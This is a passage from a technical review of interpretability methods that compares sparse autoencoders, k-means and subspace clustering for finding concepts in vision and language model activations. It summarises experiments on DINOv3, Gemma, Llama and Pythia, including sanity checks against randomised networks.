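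The penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly each concept is present. If an activation contains only one concept, at strength s, and the SAE gives it weight z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = s − λ/2, so the SAE misses concepts weaker than λ/2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. Instead, they keep a fixed number of the largest weights for each activation and set the rest to zero.

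SAEs described as sparse can differ widely in how many directions they use at once. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on 1,024-dimensional activations from 100 million image patches. Their standard SAE used 379 directions per patch on average, and a TopK version used 64.

Like k-means, SAEs gain little from representing rare or weak concepts. An entry for a concept that occurs in a share p of activations, at strength s, can reduce the average squared error by at most p(1 − p)s², the same reduction k-means gets by splitting the activations by that concept. Unlike k-means, an SAE can add entries together, so it doesn't need a separate entry for every combination of concepts.

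### Splitting and absorption

The size of an SAE's dictionary affects which concepts it finds, just as k does in clustering. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow entries in place of a general one, such as an entry for each dog breed instead of one for all dogs. None of these entries is wrong, but how many there are depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that every zebra activation contains one unit of an "animal" direction and one unit of a perpendicular direction for what is special about zebras. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

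- With separate entries for "animal" and "zebra", each with a weight of 1. The penalty is then 2λ.
- With one entry that points halfway between the two directions, with a weight of √2. The penalty is then about 1.41λ.

Both rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the single entry. The same is true of TopK SAEs, because using the single entry leaves room for another to be active. The "animal" entry then stays at zero for zebras but responds to dogs, horses and other animals. Someone who looked at its top images would call it an animal detector and might never discover that it excludes zebras.

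Beattie and colleagues use Matryoshka SAEs, a design meant to reduce feature splitting. At each training step, they pick ten random cut-off points in the list of entries, rebuild the activation from only the entries before each cut-off, and add up the ten errors. Early entries therefore have to be useful without the later ones, which encourages them to represent general concepts. This should also discourage absorption, because when the "zebra" entry comes after a cut-off, the SAE needs the "animal" entry to rebuild the activation for a zebra.

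### Concepts with similar directions

Another limitation is that the encoder computes all the weights in a single step. Suppose two concepts have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an activation contains only the first, at strength 1. The activation's projection on the second direction is 0.8. An encoder that relies on projections needs a threshold above 0.8 to keep the second concept's weight at zero, but it will then miss that concept when it occurs alone at strength 0.5.

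SAE encoders can correct for some of the overlap between the dictionary's directions by learning weights that differ from those directions, but they can't correct for all of it when there are more directions than dimensions. Costa and colleagues note that one-step methods are guaranteed to find the right entries only if no two directions are very similar. They argue that this biases SAEs towards nearly perpendicular dictionaries, although natural concepts often have similar directions.

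Their alternative, MP-SAE, chooses entries one at a time using an older algorithm called matching pursuit:

1. Start with the activation minus the shared offset.
2. Find the direction on which it has the largest projection, and use that projection as the weight.
3. Subtract that direction, multiplied by its weight, and repeat with what is left.

In the example, the first round removes the whole activation, leaving nothing to project on the second direction, so the second concept correctly gets a weight of zero. The error cannot increase from one round to the next.

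Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with four one-step SAEs on images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 entries and ten in use per image, the SAE trained with a penalty mostly learned whole digits, while the other one-step SAEs learned pen strokes. MP-SAE learned both and tended to pick a digit-like entry first, then refine it with strokes. It also rebuilt the images more accurately than the others at every sparsity level tested.

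The way an SAE enforces sparsity can determine whether its dictionary contains wholes or parts, even on the same data. However, the main experiments used simple images, and a better fit doesn't show that people would find the entries easier to interpret.

### Finding labelled objects in DINOv3

Beattie and colleagues compared k-means, PCA, semi-NMF and SAEs using DINOv3, a large image network trained without labels. They fitted each method's dictionary to patches from ImageNet photographs, then tested whether its entries matched the 151 classes in ADE20k, a set of photographs with every region labelled. For each class, they trained a simple classifier on one entry's weight at a time and kept the entry that worked best.

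The table gives three measures of how well the entries match the classes. Average precision is high when patches of the class rank near the top. Purity is the share of an entry's 16 highest-scoring patches that have the same label. A class counts as found if its best entry has an average precision of at least 0.3. The last two rows show improved SAEs.

| Method | Entries in use per patch | Variance not captured (%) | Mean average precision | Purity | Classes found (of 151) |
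|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 51 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 4 |
| PCA | 256 | 29 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 12 |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 30 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 12 |
| SAE | 379 | 17 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 40 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 59 | 0.319 | 0.808 | 61 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 21 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 87 |

The standard SAE found ten times as many classes as k-means, but the k-means clusters were purer. Dictionary size explains much of this contrast. Like the SAE, k-means had 16,384 entries, or about 108 clusters per class. If a class were spread evenly over 108 clusters, even a perfectly pure cluster would contain less than 1% of the class's patches, so the cluster's average precision would be close to zero.

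Hawasly and colleagues don't penalise this kind of fragmentation in their alignment score, but Beattie and colleagues do, because they require a single entry to find the whole class. They argue that people can't browse a dictionary for new concepts unless each entry makes sense by itself. But this requirement makes the result depend heavily on k, and they report only one value. They trained SAEs with a range of learning rates and sparsity penalties, and chose the best using ADE20k labels from separate training images.

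Fragmentation doesn't explain why the cluster that best matched "person" responded to roads, whereas semi-NMF and the SAE both found recognisable entries for "person" and "toilet". PCA and semi-NMF allow many entries to be active at once, but they also did much worse than the SAE, so combining entries is not enough to recover these classes. However, they had far fewer entries than the SAE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

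The Matryoshka SAE captured less of the variance than k-means but found 15 times as many classes. Beattie and colleagues conclude that fit and sparsity measure how well a method compresses activations, not whether its entries correspond to concepts.

Scores also depended on the network and layer. Beattie and colleagues trained a Matryoshka TopK SAE on a different network, Perception Encoder, and its mean average precision was only 0.110, not much better than PCA's score with DINOv3. In DINOv3, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.076 at layer 14 and 0.319 at layer 24, the last. A comparison in a middle layer could therefore have made SAEs look poor at finding objects.

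### Rare parts and butterfly wings

The effect of rarity also appears in a test on photographs of fish. Beattie and colleagues trained Matryoshka TopK SAEs on 56,300 images and checked whether the entries matched ten labelled body parts in other images. They found seven of the ten by the same standard as before, and the parts that covered more patches generally had better matches. The error formula predicts this pattern, though small parts may also be harder to detect for other reasons.

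They also used SAEs to search for traits that distinguish two species of butterfly that mimic each other. They ranked entries by

selectivity = 2 · |AUROC − ½|

where AUROC measures how well an entry's highest weight in each image separates the two species. This needs labels for species but not for traits. For each of three pairs of subspecies, an expert examined the five top-ranked entries, and between three and five of them corresponded to traits that biologists already used to tell the butterflies apart. Clusters could be ranked in the same way, but this experiment didn't include them.

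### Scoring clusters by degree

k-means needn't be limited to a yes-or-no answer. A researcher can use each centroid as a direction and score every patch or token by its projection on it, as Rumbelow did in the AxBench test. This removes part of the handicap that k-means had with ADE20k, because a cluster can then give high scores to examples that belong to its neighbours.

Goldberg and colleagues also score centroids this way, and compare them with pretrained SAEs and with directions they train using labels. For most kinds of direction, the best results came from a strict threshold that only a concept's strongest tokens could pass. For example, detection using directions from linear classifiers in a Llama model was usually best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens passed.

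SAEs were the exception, as their detection accuracy was competitive but changed little with the threshold, probably because training had already pushed most weak weights to zero. Some of an SAE's advantage over clustering may therefore come from ignoring weak signals rather than from having better directions. A centroid with a well-chosen threshold could gain that part of the advantage, but choosing the threshold requires labelled examples.

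### A comparison that k-means won

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They studied an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and averaged the layer's activations over all positions to get 256 numbers per image. They then compared the layer's neurons with directions from k-means, PCA, NMF, an SAE and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals.

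The interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that activate a direction most. The similarity comes from LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in another network. The index (higher is better) averaged −0.0159 for k-means and −0.0188 for the best SAE. k-means also beat the other methods, and its scores were about the same with 128, 256 or 512 clusters.

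The units are arbitrary, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret. To check the measure, Klindt and colleagues used earlier data in which people predicted which of two images would activate a neuron. LPIPS agreed with people's choices moderately well in early layers, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, and less well in later ones, so the researchers limited their main analysis to an early layer. They didn't ask people to judge the k-means or SAE directions.

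Several features of this design favour clustering. An entry scores well on the index if its top images resemble one another, and a dictionary's score doesn't fall if it divides a concept among many entries or leaves concepts out. The index therefore measures something close to purity, and k-means also beat the standard SAE on purity in the ADE20k test. In some analyses, Klindt and colleagues also scored images by their distance from a centroid. This helps clustering because five images close to the same point must be close to one another, while five images far along the same direction can differ in every other way.

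The results also depend on the layer and the images. A CIFAR-10 photograph usually shows one object, and averaging over positions leaves one activation per image. In an early layer, that activation may mostly reflect overall colour and texture. When Klindt and colleagues tested how predictable the directions were, k-means improved on single neurons most when they compared images by colour and least when they compared them by object label. The ADE20k test uses object labels, so k-means could do well in one study and badly in the other without the results conflicting.

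The SAEs also differed greatly. Klindt and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 activations, while Beattie and colleagues used 2,000 times as many. Improvements in SAE design alone raised average precision on ADE20k from 0.224 to 0.389, so a result from one early SAE is weak evidence about the method in general.

One of their other findings does support the idea that centroids are special. When they moved from one centroid towards another, the images closest to the intermediate points were less alike than those near either centroid. If the layer represented a smooth range between the two, the images in between should have been about as similar to one another as those near the centroids.

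### When concepts exclude one another

Hill and colleagues compare SAEs with clustering in a setting where it matters whether several concepts can occur together. Their networks learn a separate vector for each broad concept. To split a concept, they divide the training images by whether the network detects it, then apply an SAE or a clustering algorithm to the vectors in each group.

The clustering algorithm is TURTLE rather than k-means. It uses the activations of several networks at once to search for labels that linear classifiers can reproduce with a wide gap between groups. Since it looks for separable groups rather than compact ones, it could find a concept that k-means misses when something else varies more. It still puts each image in exactly one group.

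Hill and colleagues matched the results to narrower concepts that people had labelled but the original networks had not learned. They then trained new networks to predict the discovered concepts and measured how well the predictions agreed with the human labels on test images.

| Dataset | AUROC with clustering | AUROC with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Simple shapes | 0.94 | 0.93 |
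| Birds | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Kitchens | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Only the difference for birds is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The pattern is consistent with mutual exclusion, since a handwritten digit can't be both a 6 and a 7, while a kitchen can contain several ingredients. But the clustering method had access to more than one network, and Hill and colleagues used different procedures to match clusters and SAE entries to human labels. These differences in method could explain gaps of a few hundredths.

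Clustering also took more computation, because it had to be repeated for every possible number of clusters to find the one with the highest silhouette score. This score is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, so it again favours compact clusters, even though TURTLE does not.

They tested only the SAE concepts with people. Twenty participants judged whether ImageNet photographs that the method had labelled with a discovered concept showed what the concept's name described. The participants said yes 55% of the time, compared with 1% for photographs picked at random. A vision-language model had chosen the names, so some of the failures may be good concepts with bad names. The photographs also didn't have to be a concept's strongest examples, which makes this a harder test than the ones that ACE's trimmed clusters passed almost perfectly.

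## Clusters with internal structure

Some methods fall between k-means and SAEs. They keep the clusters but give each one a few directions of its own to describe how its members differ. In a cluster of film words, for example, one direction might separate horror from comedy, a distinction that would not apply to a cluster of place names.

### Grouping by subspace

In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) assume that the activations of a concept lie in a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. Their method groups activations that share a subspace, even if they are far apart:

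1. Run a set of images through a classifier and collect the activations at single positions of a convolutional layer.
2. Write each activation as a weighted sum of a few of the others, aⱼ ≈ b₁ⱼa₁ + b₂ⱼa₂ + …, with bⱼⱼ = 0 so that no activation can be used to rebuild itself.
3. Remove outliers and repeat step 2.
4. Link each pair of activations with strength |bᵢⱼ| + |bⱼᵢ|, and divide them into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between.
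5. Run PCA on each cluster and keep as many directions as its members appear to need.

Step 2 works because two activations from a plane are usually enough to rebuild a third from the same plane, while activations from elsewhere help little. A rule that favours sums with few terms will therefore link activations that share a subspace.

In an invented example, three image patches show stripes at different strengths and have the activations (1, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0). Three others show grass and have (0, 1), (0, 6) and (0, 7). Separating stripes from grass gives J = 6.9, but k-means can lower J to 6.4 by putting the faintest striped patch with the grass, or the faintest grass patch with the stripes. Subspace clustering separates the two concepts because the activations within each concept are multiples of one another. k-means with cosine distance would also succeed here, but it could fail if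 each concept filled a plane, since two activations in the same plane can be at right angles.

A patch that shows both concepts, such as (6, 6), is still a problem because rebuilding it requires one striped patch and one grass patch, which links the two clusters. Like k-means, the method works best when each activation contains one concept.

In photographs of basketball, the clusters corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls. Directions from PCA were harder to identify, and none corresponded to the ball. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that players' shirts vary too much in colour for a single direction to represent them, so PCA has to split them across several.

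### Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery

A second paper by the same researchers compares subspace clustering with k-means. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) find clusters with either algorithm, then use PCA to give each cluster a subspace. They write a new activation as a sum of one part from each subspace and a remainder perpendicular to all of them:

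a = a₁ + a₂ + … + a⊥

The clustering step puts each activation in one cluster, but this sum allows several concepts to be present at once. For example, the activation for an image patch showing a zebra in long grass can have large components in both the "stripes" and "grass" subspaces.

In the last layer before the class scores, the score for a class is w · a plus a constant, where w is the class's list of weights. The score therefore splits in the same way:

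w · a = w · a₁ + w · a₂ + … + w · a⊥

Each term is one concept's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation. However, it would hold for randomly chosen subspaces too, because the remainder absorbs whatever the concepts miss. A more informative measure is the share of w that lies within the concepts' subspaces,

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

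where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all of them. Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, this one needs no images, but it also ignores how much the activations vary in each direction.

The table shows what each method needed to reach η = 0.5, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The network was a version of ResNet50 whose last layer has 2,048 dimensions.

| Method | Concepts needed | Directions per concept |
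|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| k-means, then PCA in each cluster | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA alone | 146.7 | 1 |

k-means needed the fewest concepts, but Vielhaben and colleagues found them very broad and hard to tell apart. They prefer subspace clustering, which reached the same η with about 30 times fewer concepts than PCA. But multiplying the two columns gives roughly 210 directions for subspace clustering, 200 for k-means and 150 for PCA. Subspaces made the list of concepts shorter without reducing the number of directions, and a concept with 44 directions may be harder to understand than a concept with one.

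Vielhaben and colleagues also painted over the parts of each photograph that showed a concept, starting with the concept that contributed most. When they removed the same area, accuracy fell faster with subspace clustering than with k-means or ACE. When they forced the subspaces to be perpendicular, removing concepts after the first hardly changed accuracy, because the first covered the whole object and the others were barely active. In one photograph of a golden retriever, only the unconstrained subspace clusters separated the dog's head from its fur.

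The results depended on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts gave η = 0.89 in the original ResNet50 and 0.49 in the version used above, which has the same architecture but was trained with a newer procedure.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, was the first paper to test MCD on people. It also introduced a variant, HU-MCD, which first cuts photographs into segments using the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines that people had checked or drawn. HU-MCD masks each segment's surroundings inside the network, instead of filling them with grey as ACE does, so the activation depends almost entirely on the segment. It then applies sparse subspace clustering, as MCD does.

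Forty-one participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five groups of examples the region belonged to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants also marked the groups they could recognise and described them in one or two words. Each person answered five questions per method.

| Method | Clustering | Correct group (%) | Recognisable (%) | Recognisable, with a unique description (%) |
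|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | Sparse subspace | 70.2 | 67.1 | 61.0 |
| ACE | k-means | 42.9 | 45.7 | 37.8 |
| MCD | Sparse subspace | 31.2 | 50.3 | 38.4 |

HU-MCD had the highest accuracy and MCD the lowest, even though they use the same clustering algorithm. How the researchers cut up and masked the photographs therefore mattered a great deal. ACE, which uses k-means, also beat MCD. The study gives no evidence that subspaces make concepts easier to recognise. Testing this would require running both clustering algorithms on the same segments.

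Grobrügge and colleagues attribute MCD's low accuracy to the similarity of its concepts within each class. People could often name a concept but not distinguish it from the others. The study's design may have contributed, because the researchers made MCD return at least five concepts per class.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

For language models, Shafran and colleagues use a statistical model from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analysers. It treats every activation as though it came from one of K regions:

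x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the centroid of region k, and Wₖ contains the region's directions of variation (ten in these experiments). The ten numbers in z give how far the activation lies from the centroid along each direction. If Wₖ were zero and the noise equal in every direction, the model would be close to k-means.

Training starts with k-means on 4 million activations. It then adjusts the centroids and directions together on 100 million activations to maximize the probability the model assigns to the data. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Each region has a centroid and ten directions, so the largest dictionary contains 352,000 vectors.

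An activation's share in each region depends on the region's shape as well as its distance:

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where πₖ is the region's overall share of activations and N is a normal density whose spread Cₖ combines Wₖ with the noise. Suppose that a broad region for films is centred at 0 along some direction with a standard deviation of 3, and an equally common narrow region for the word "National" is centred at 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An activation at 4 is closer to the centre of the "National" region, so k-means would put it there. But it is four standard deviations from that centre and only 1.3 from the centre of the film region. If the regions are otherwise alike, the mixture gives the film region over 99% of the activation.

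The ten directions within a region have no fixed meaning individually, because rotating them within their subspace gives exactly the same model. The data can determine only the subspace. Even so, single directions were often easy to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, the centroid of the "National" region promoted words such as "Museum" and "Championship". One of its directions promoted "Football" and "Hockey", and another promoted "Committee" and "Congress".

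As the number of regions grew, most regions in Gemma-2-2B became narrow, often centred on a single word. In Llama-3.1-8B, most regions covered broader themes even when there were 32,000 of them.

### What centroids miss

To test whether the model uses these regions, Shafran and colleagues tried to locate specific variables in its activations. Three of their tests come from RAVEL and concern a city's continent, language and country. The fourth uses multiple-choice questions, where the model has to track the correct answer's position in the list. In each test, a procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) used labels to select which dictionary entries to change.

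The table shows accuracy in per cent. DBM also appears as a separate supervised baseline, alongside distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labels to learn its own directions.

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
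| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs on every task and came close to DAS on several. But for these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained the mixtures on the benchmark's training examples. In prompts about cities, differences between continents probably account for much more of the variation than in ordinary text, which makes them easier to find. SAEs trained on general text would not have this advantage.

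They then repeated the tests on Gemma-2-2B using only the centroids.

| Variable | Centroids and directions (%) | Centroids only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85.7 | 86 |
| Language | 64.0 | 64 |
| Country | 60.0 | 59 |
| Answer position | 80.2 | 39 |

For the three attributes of cities, an activation's region was as useful as its position within the region. For the answer's position, removing the directions halved the accuracy. The model evidently represents this variable largely through differences within regions, which k-means would treat as error.

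This is the most direct evidence so far that clusters alone can be enough for some variables and not for others. However, it comes from one model and includes only one task where the centroids failed. The centroids also differ from those k-means would return, because training had adjusted them along with the directions. A finer clustering of the same activations might still have recovered the answer's position by separating the positions into different regions.

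### Steering and interpretability

Shafran and colleagues also used the centroids to steer what the models write. They replaced an activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ, which moves it towards a centroid μ, and had the model continue the words "I think that". For comparison, they added SAE directions to the activation. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept, and the final score combined the two ratings.

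In Gemma-2-2B, the median score for centroids was about twice that for SAE directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the centroid score was about a third higher than the SAE score on average, although centroids did less well at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than any unsupervised method, as did ReFT-r1, which learns directions from labelled examples.

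The ratings depended partly on how well each entry was described. A direction that reliably changed the text would score badly if its description was wrong. The descriptions of centroids and SAE directions also came from different procedures.

The same problem affects a striking result about interpretability. For 50 activations per method, Shafran and colleagues added up the lengths of the parts that made sense in context and divided by the total length of all the parts. The average was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs. But the two figures rest on different criteria:

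- For an SAE, a language model judged whether the existing description of each active direction related to the text.
- For a mixture, each activation had only two parts, the centroid and the offset from it. The offset counted as interpretable if people saw a concept shared by the activation's nearest neighbours within the region that was weaker or absent among the most distant members.

Neighbours within a region often have something in common, and nobody had to describe it in advance. SAE directions might also have scored higher if they had been judged by their nearest examples. The gap in scores is therefore weak evidence about which method's parts are easier to understand, although two parts are certainly easier to inspect than dozens.

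A single concept can also span several regions. Emotion, for example, had separate regions for happiness and surprise. For 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, a language model judged whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two did for 36%, and all three did for 20%. The importance of these figures depends on how often regions picked at random would also appear to share a theme. If the judgements are right, a researcher who wants the concept "emotion" has to add a second step that groups related regions.

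### Finding circles by clustering directions

Engels and colleagues used clustering in this second stage when they found the weekday circle. They clustered the directions in an SAE's dictionary instead of the activations. In the simpler version of their method, they linked every pair of directions whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, then treated each connected set as a cluster.

An SAE's penalty on its weights explains why this could work. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. The SAE could represent the circle with horizontal and vertical directions, but a day 51 degrees round would then need weights of 0.62 and 0.78, for a total penalty of 1.40λ. With a separate direction for each day, the penalty is λ. The directions for neighbouring days then have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 links them into a ring. Days on opposite sides end up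 in the same cluster even though their similarity is −0.90. k-means would be unlikely to keep all seven together, because the ring's centroid is far from every day.

For each cluster, Engels and colleagues rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's directions, and measured how hard the resulting shape was to split into simpler concepts. Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the measures differently, the months fell to 105th. They had already identified these three by eye, and they don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Their clustering may have missed some, or most may need more than two dimensions.

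To check whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but solved only eight, about as many as it would by guessing. In the two larger models, the researchers then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

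The plane found by clustering also worked in Mistral. At layer 8, interventions in this plane put the new answer's score an average of 2.0 above the original's, compared with 2.6 for a plane fitted using labels. When the researchers applied both planes at layer 6, the clustered plane gave a lead of 2.3, but the labelled plane left the two answers about level. They still needed labels to locate each day within the clustered plane.

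### Seven spokes

These experiments show that the models use the circle for weekday arithmetic, but not that the positions between days mean anything. Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output. This may explain why earlier work found a continuous effect.

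They also tested whether a position between two days could represent uncertainty, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved from one of the days towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it towards the other day. When both days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when one day was certain.

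This resembles a small mixture of factor analysers, with seven regions that each have a direction tracking certainty. Centroids alone would identify the day but not the certainty. The pattern of slow and fast changes is weaker evidence for separate regions, because it partly reflects changes in the model's scores for the weekday names.

### Curved concepts in sparse autoencoders

Concepts such as colour and temperature can take intermediate values, so they may not divide into regions so neatly. Bhalla and colleagues asked how SAEs represent their curved shapes. They distinguish three outcomes:

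- Capture: a few directions span the whole shape and are active together.
- Shattering: each direction covers a small part of the shape, and different parts use different directions.
- Dilution: many overlapping directions share the shape, with no small set sufficient to rebuild it.

They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and mostly found dilution. Rebuilding a shape well took many more directions than it had dimensions. In the shape representing calendar years, some directions responded to a particular final digit and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who examined only one of these directions would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a continuous representation of time.

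Clustering could reassemble the pieces, but Bhalla and colleagues found that the cosine similarity used by Engels and colleagues was a poor guide to which directions belong together. Two directions that jointly span a shape can be perpendicular, and so can two that cover distant parts of it. They instead looked at when directions are active. Setting sᵢ to 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't, they fitted

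p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs. The term hᵢ accounts for how often a direction is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two directions tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other directions. Both signs can indicate a shared shape, since directions that cover different days of the week should rarely be active at the same time.

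This measure grouped the directions for colours, days and temperature correctly, while cosine similarity did not. The comparison used only the top three directions for each concept, which the researchers had selected with labels. They then applied the measure without labels and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. But some directions respond to several concepts at once, which makes the groups less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues therefore call the procedure a workaround and argue for new methods that look for whole shapes from the start.

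## Checks against random networks, repeated runs and human labels

A group of activations can make sense to people without revealing anything the network has learned, because the method may only be picking up structure in the text or photographs themselves. The groups may also change when the method is run again, or match a known concept only because there were thousands of candidates. Researchers have a check for each problem. They have mostly applied these checks to SAEs, but the same reasoning applies to clusters.

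### Networks that have learned nothing

If training is what gives a network its concepts, a network with random weights shouldn't have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores for SAEs reflect this. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

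- The trained model.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained input and output vectors for individual tokens left in place.
- A control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so that the same word looked different every time.

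For 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly. Then, given passages with some tokens marked, the model used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. The two versions' scores differed more in small models. An earlier study of one-layer models by Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated trained networks from random ones.

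The control suggests that a random network can do so well because its inputs are consistent. In every other version, a given token always starts from the same vector, and the random layers turn it into another vector that is just as consistent. For example, one feature from layer 24 of a randomised model responded to the word "tasks" in a text about earning cryptocurrency and in one about mitochondria. The feature is easy to explain, even though the network has learned nothing about tasks.

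The same holds for inputs that combine several concepts. If an input h is a sum of directions w with strengths f, then multiplying it by a random matrix R gives

Rh = f₁(Rw₁) + f₂(Rw₂) + …

The directions change but the strengths f stay the same, so an SAE may still recover them. In toy experiments, random layers even made some data easier to write as a sum of a few parts. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each effect contributes in language models.

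Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores don't show. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features from the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found learned concepts, not that SAEs fail to find them. The result may also be specific to language, since an earlier study of networks trained on chess found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

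Heap and colleagues ran this check on SAEs, not clusters, but clusters probably have the same weakness. Multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves the relative distances between points, so activations for "tasks" that start close together should stay close. k-means could then find a "tasks" cluster in a random network, and the cluster would pass an intruder or decoy test.

Clusters that group different words, such as the land animals Dalvi and colleagues found in BERT, are more promising evidence. But the token vectors alone could produce these clusters if words with similar meanings already have similar vectors. Clustering a copy of the model with its trained token vectors but random layers would show whether the trained layers added anything, much as Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline did for linear probes.

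### Dictionaries that have learned little

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity with the starting values had to stay at or above 0.8. In a third, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the directions and the threshold at which each became active.

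The table shows results for SAEs with 73,728 directions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most useful entry, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing is the score on the RAVEL benchmark.

| Version | Share of variance captured | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
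| Nearly fixed directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They report baseline scores of 0.69 for probing, 0.73 for editing and 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.72, 0.72 and 0.90 for the trained SAEs. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both. Across all the layers and models tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

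The nearly fixed directions are also less random than they sound, because they still have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that value, while two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The fixed encoder is a stricter test because chance largely determines which inputs activate each entry. About 30% of its entries still scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so almost any large dictionary will probably contain some coherent entries.

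The editing test also has a weakness. Its score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5. At layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

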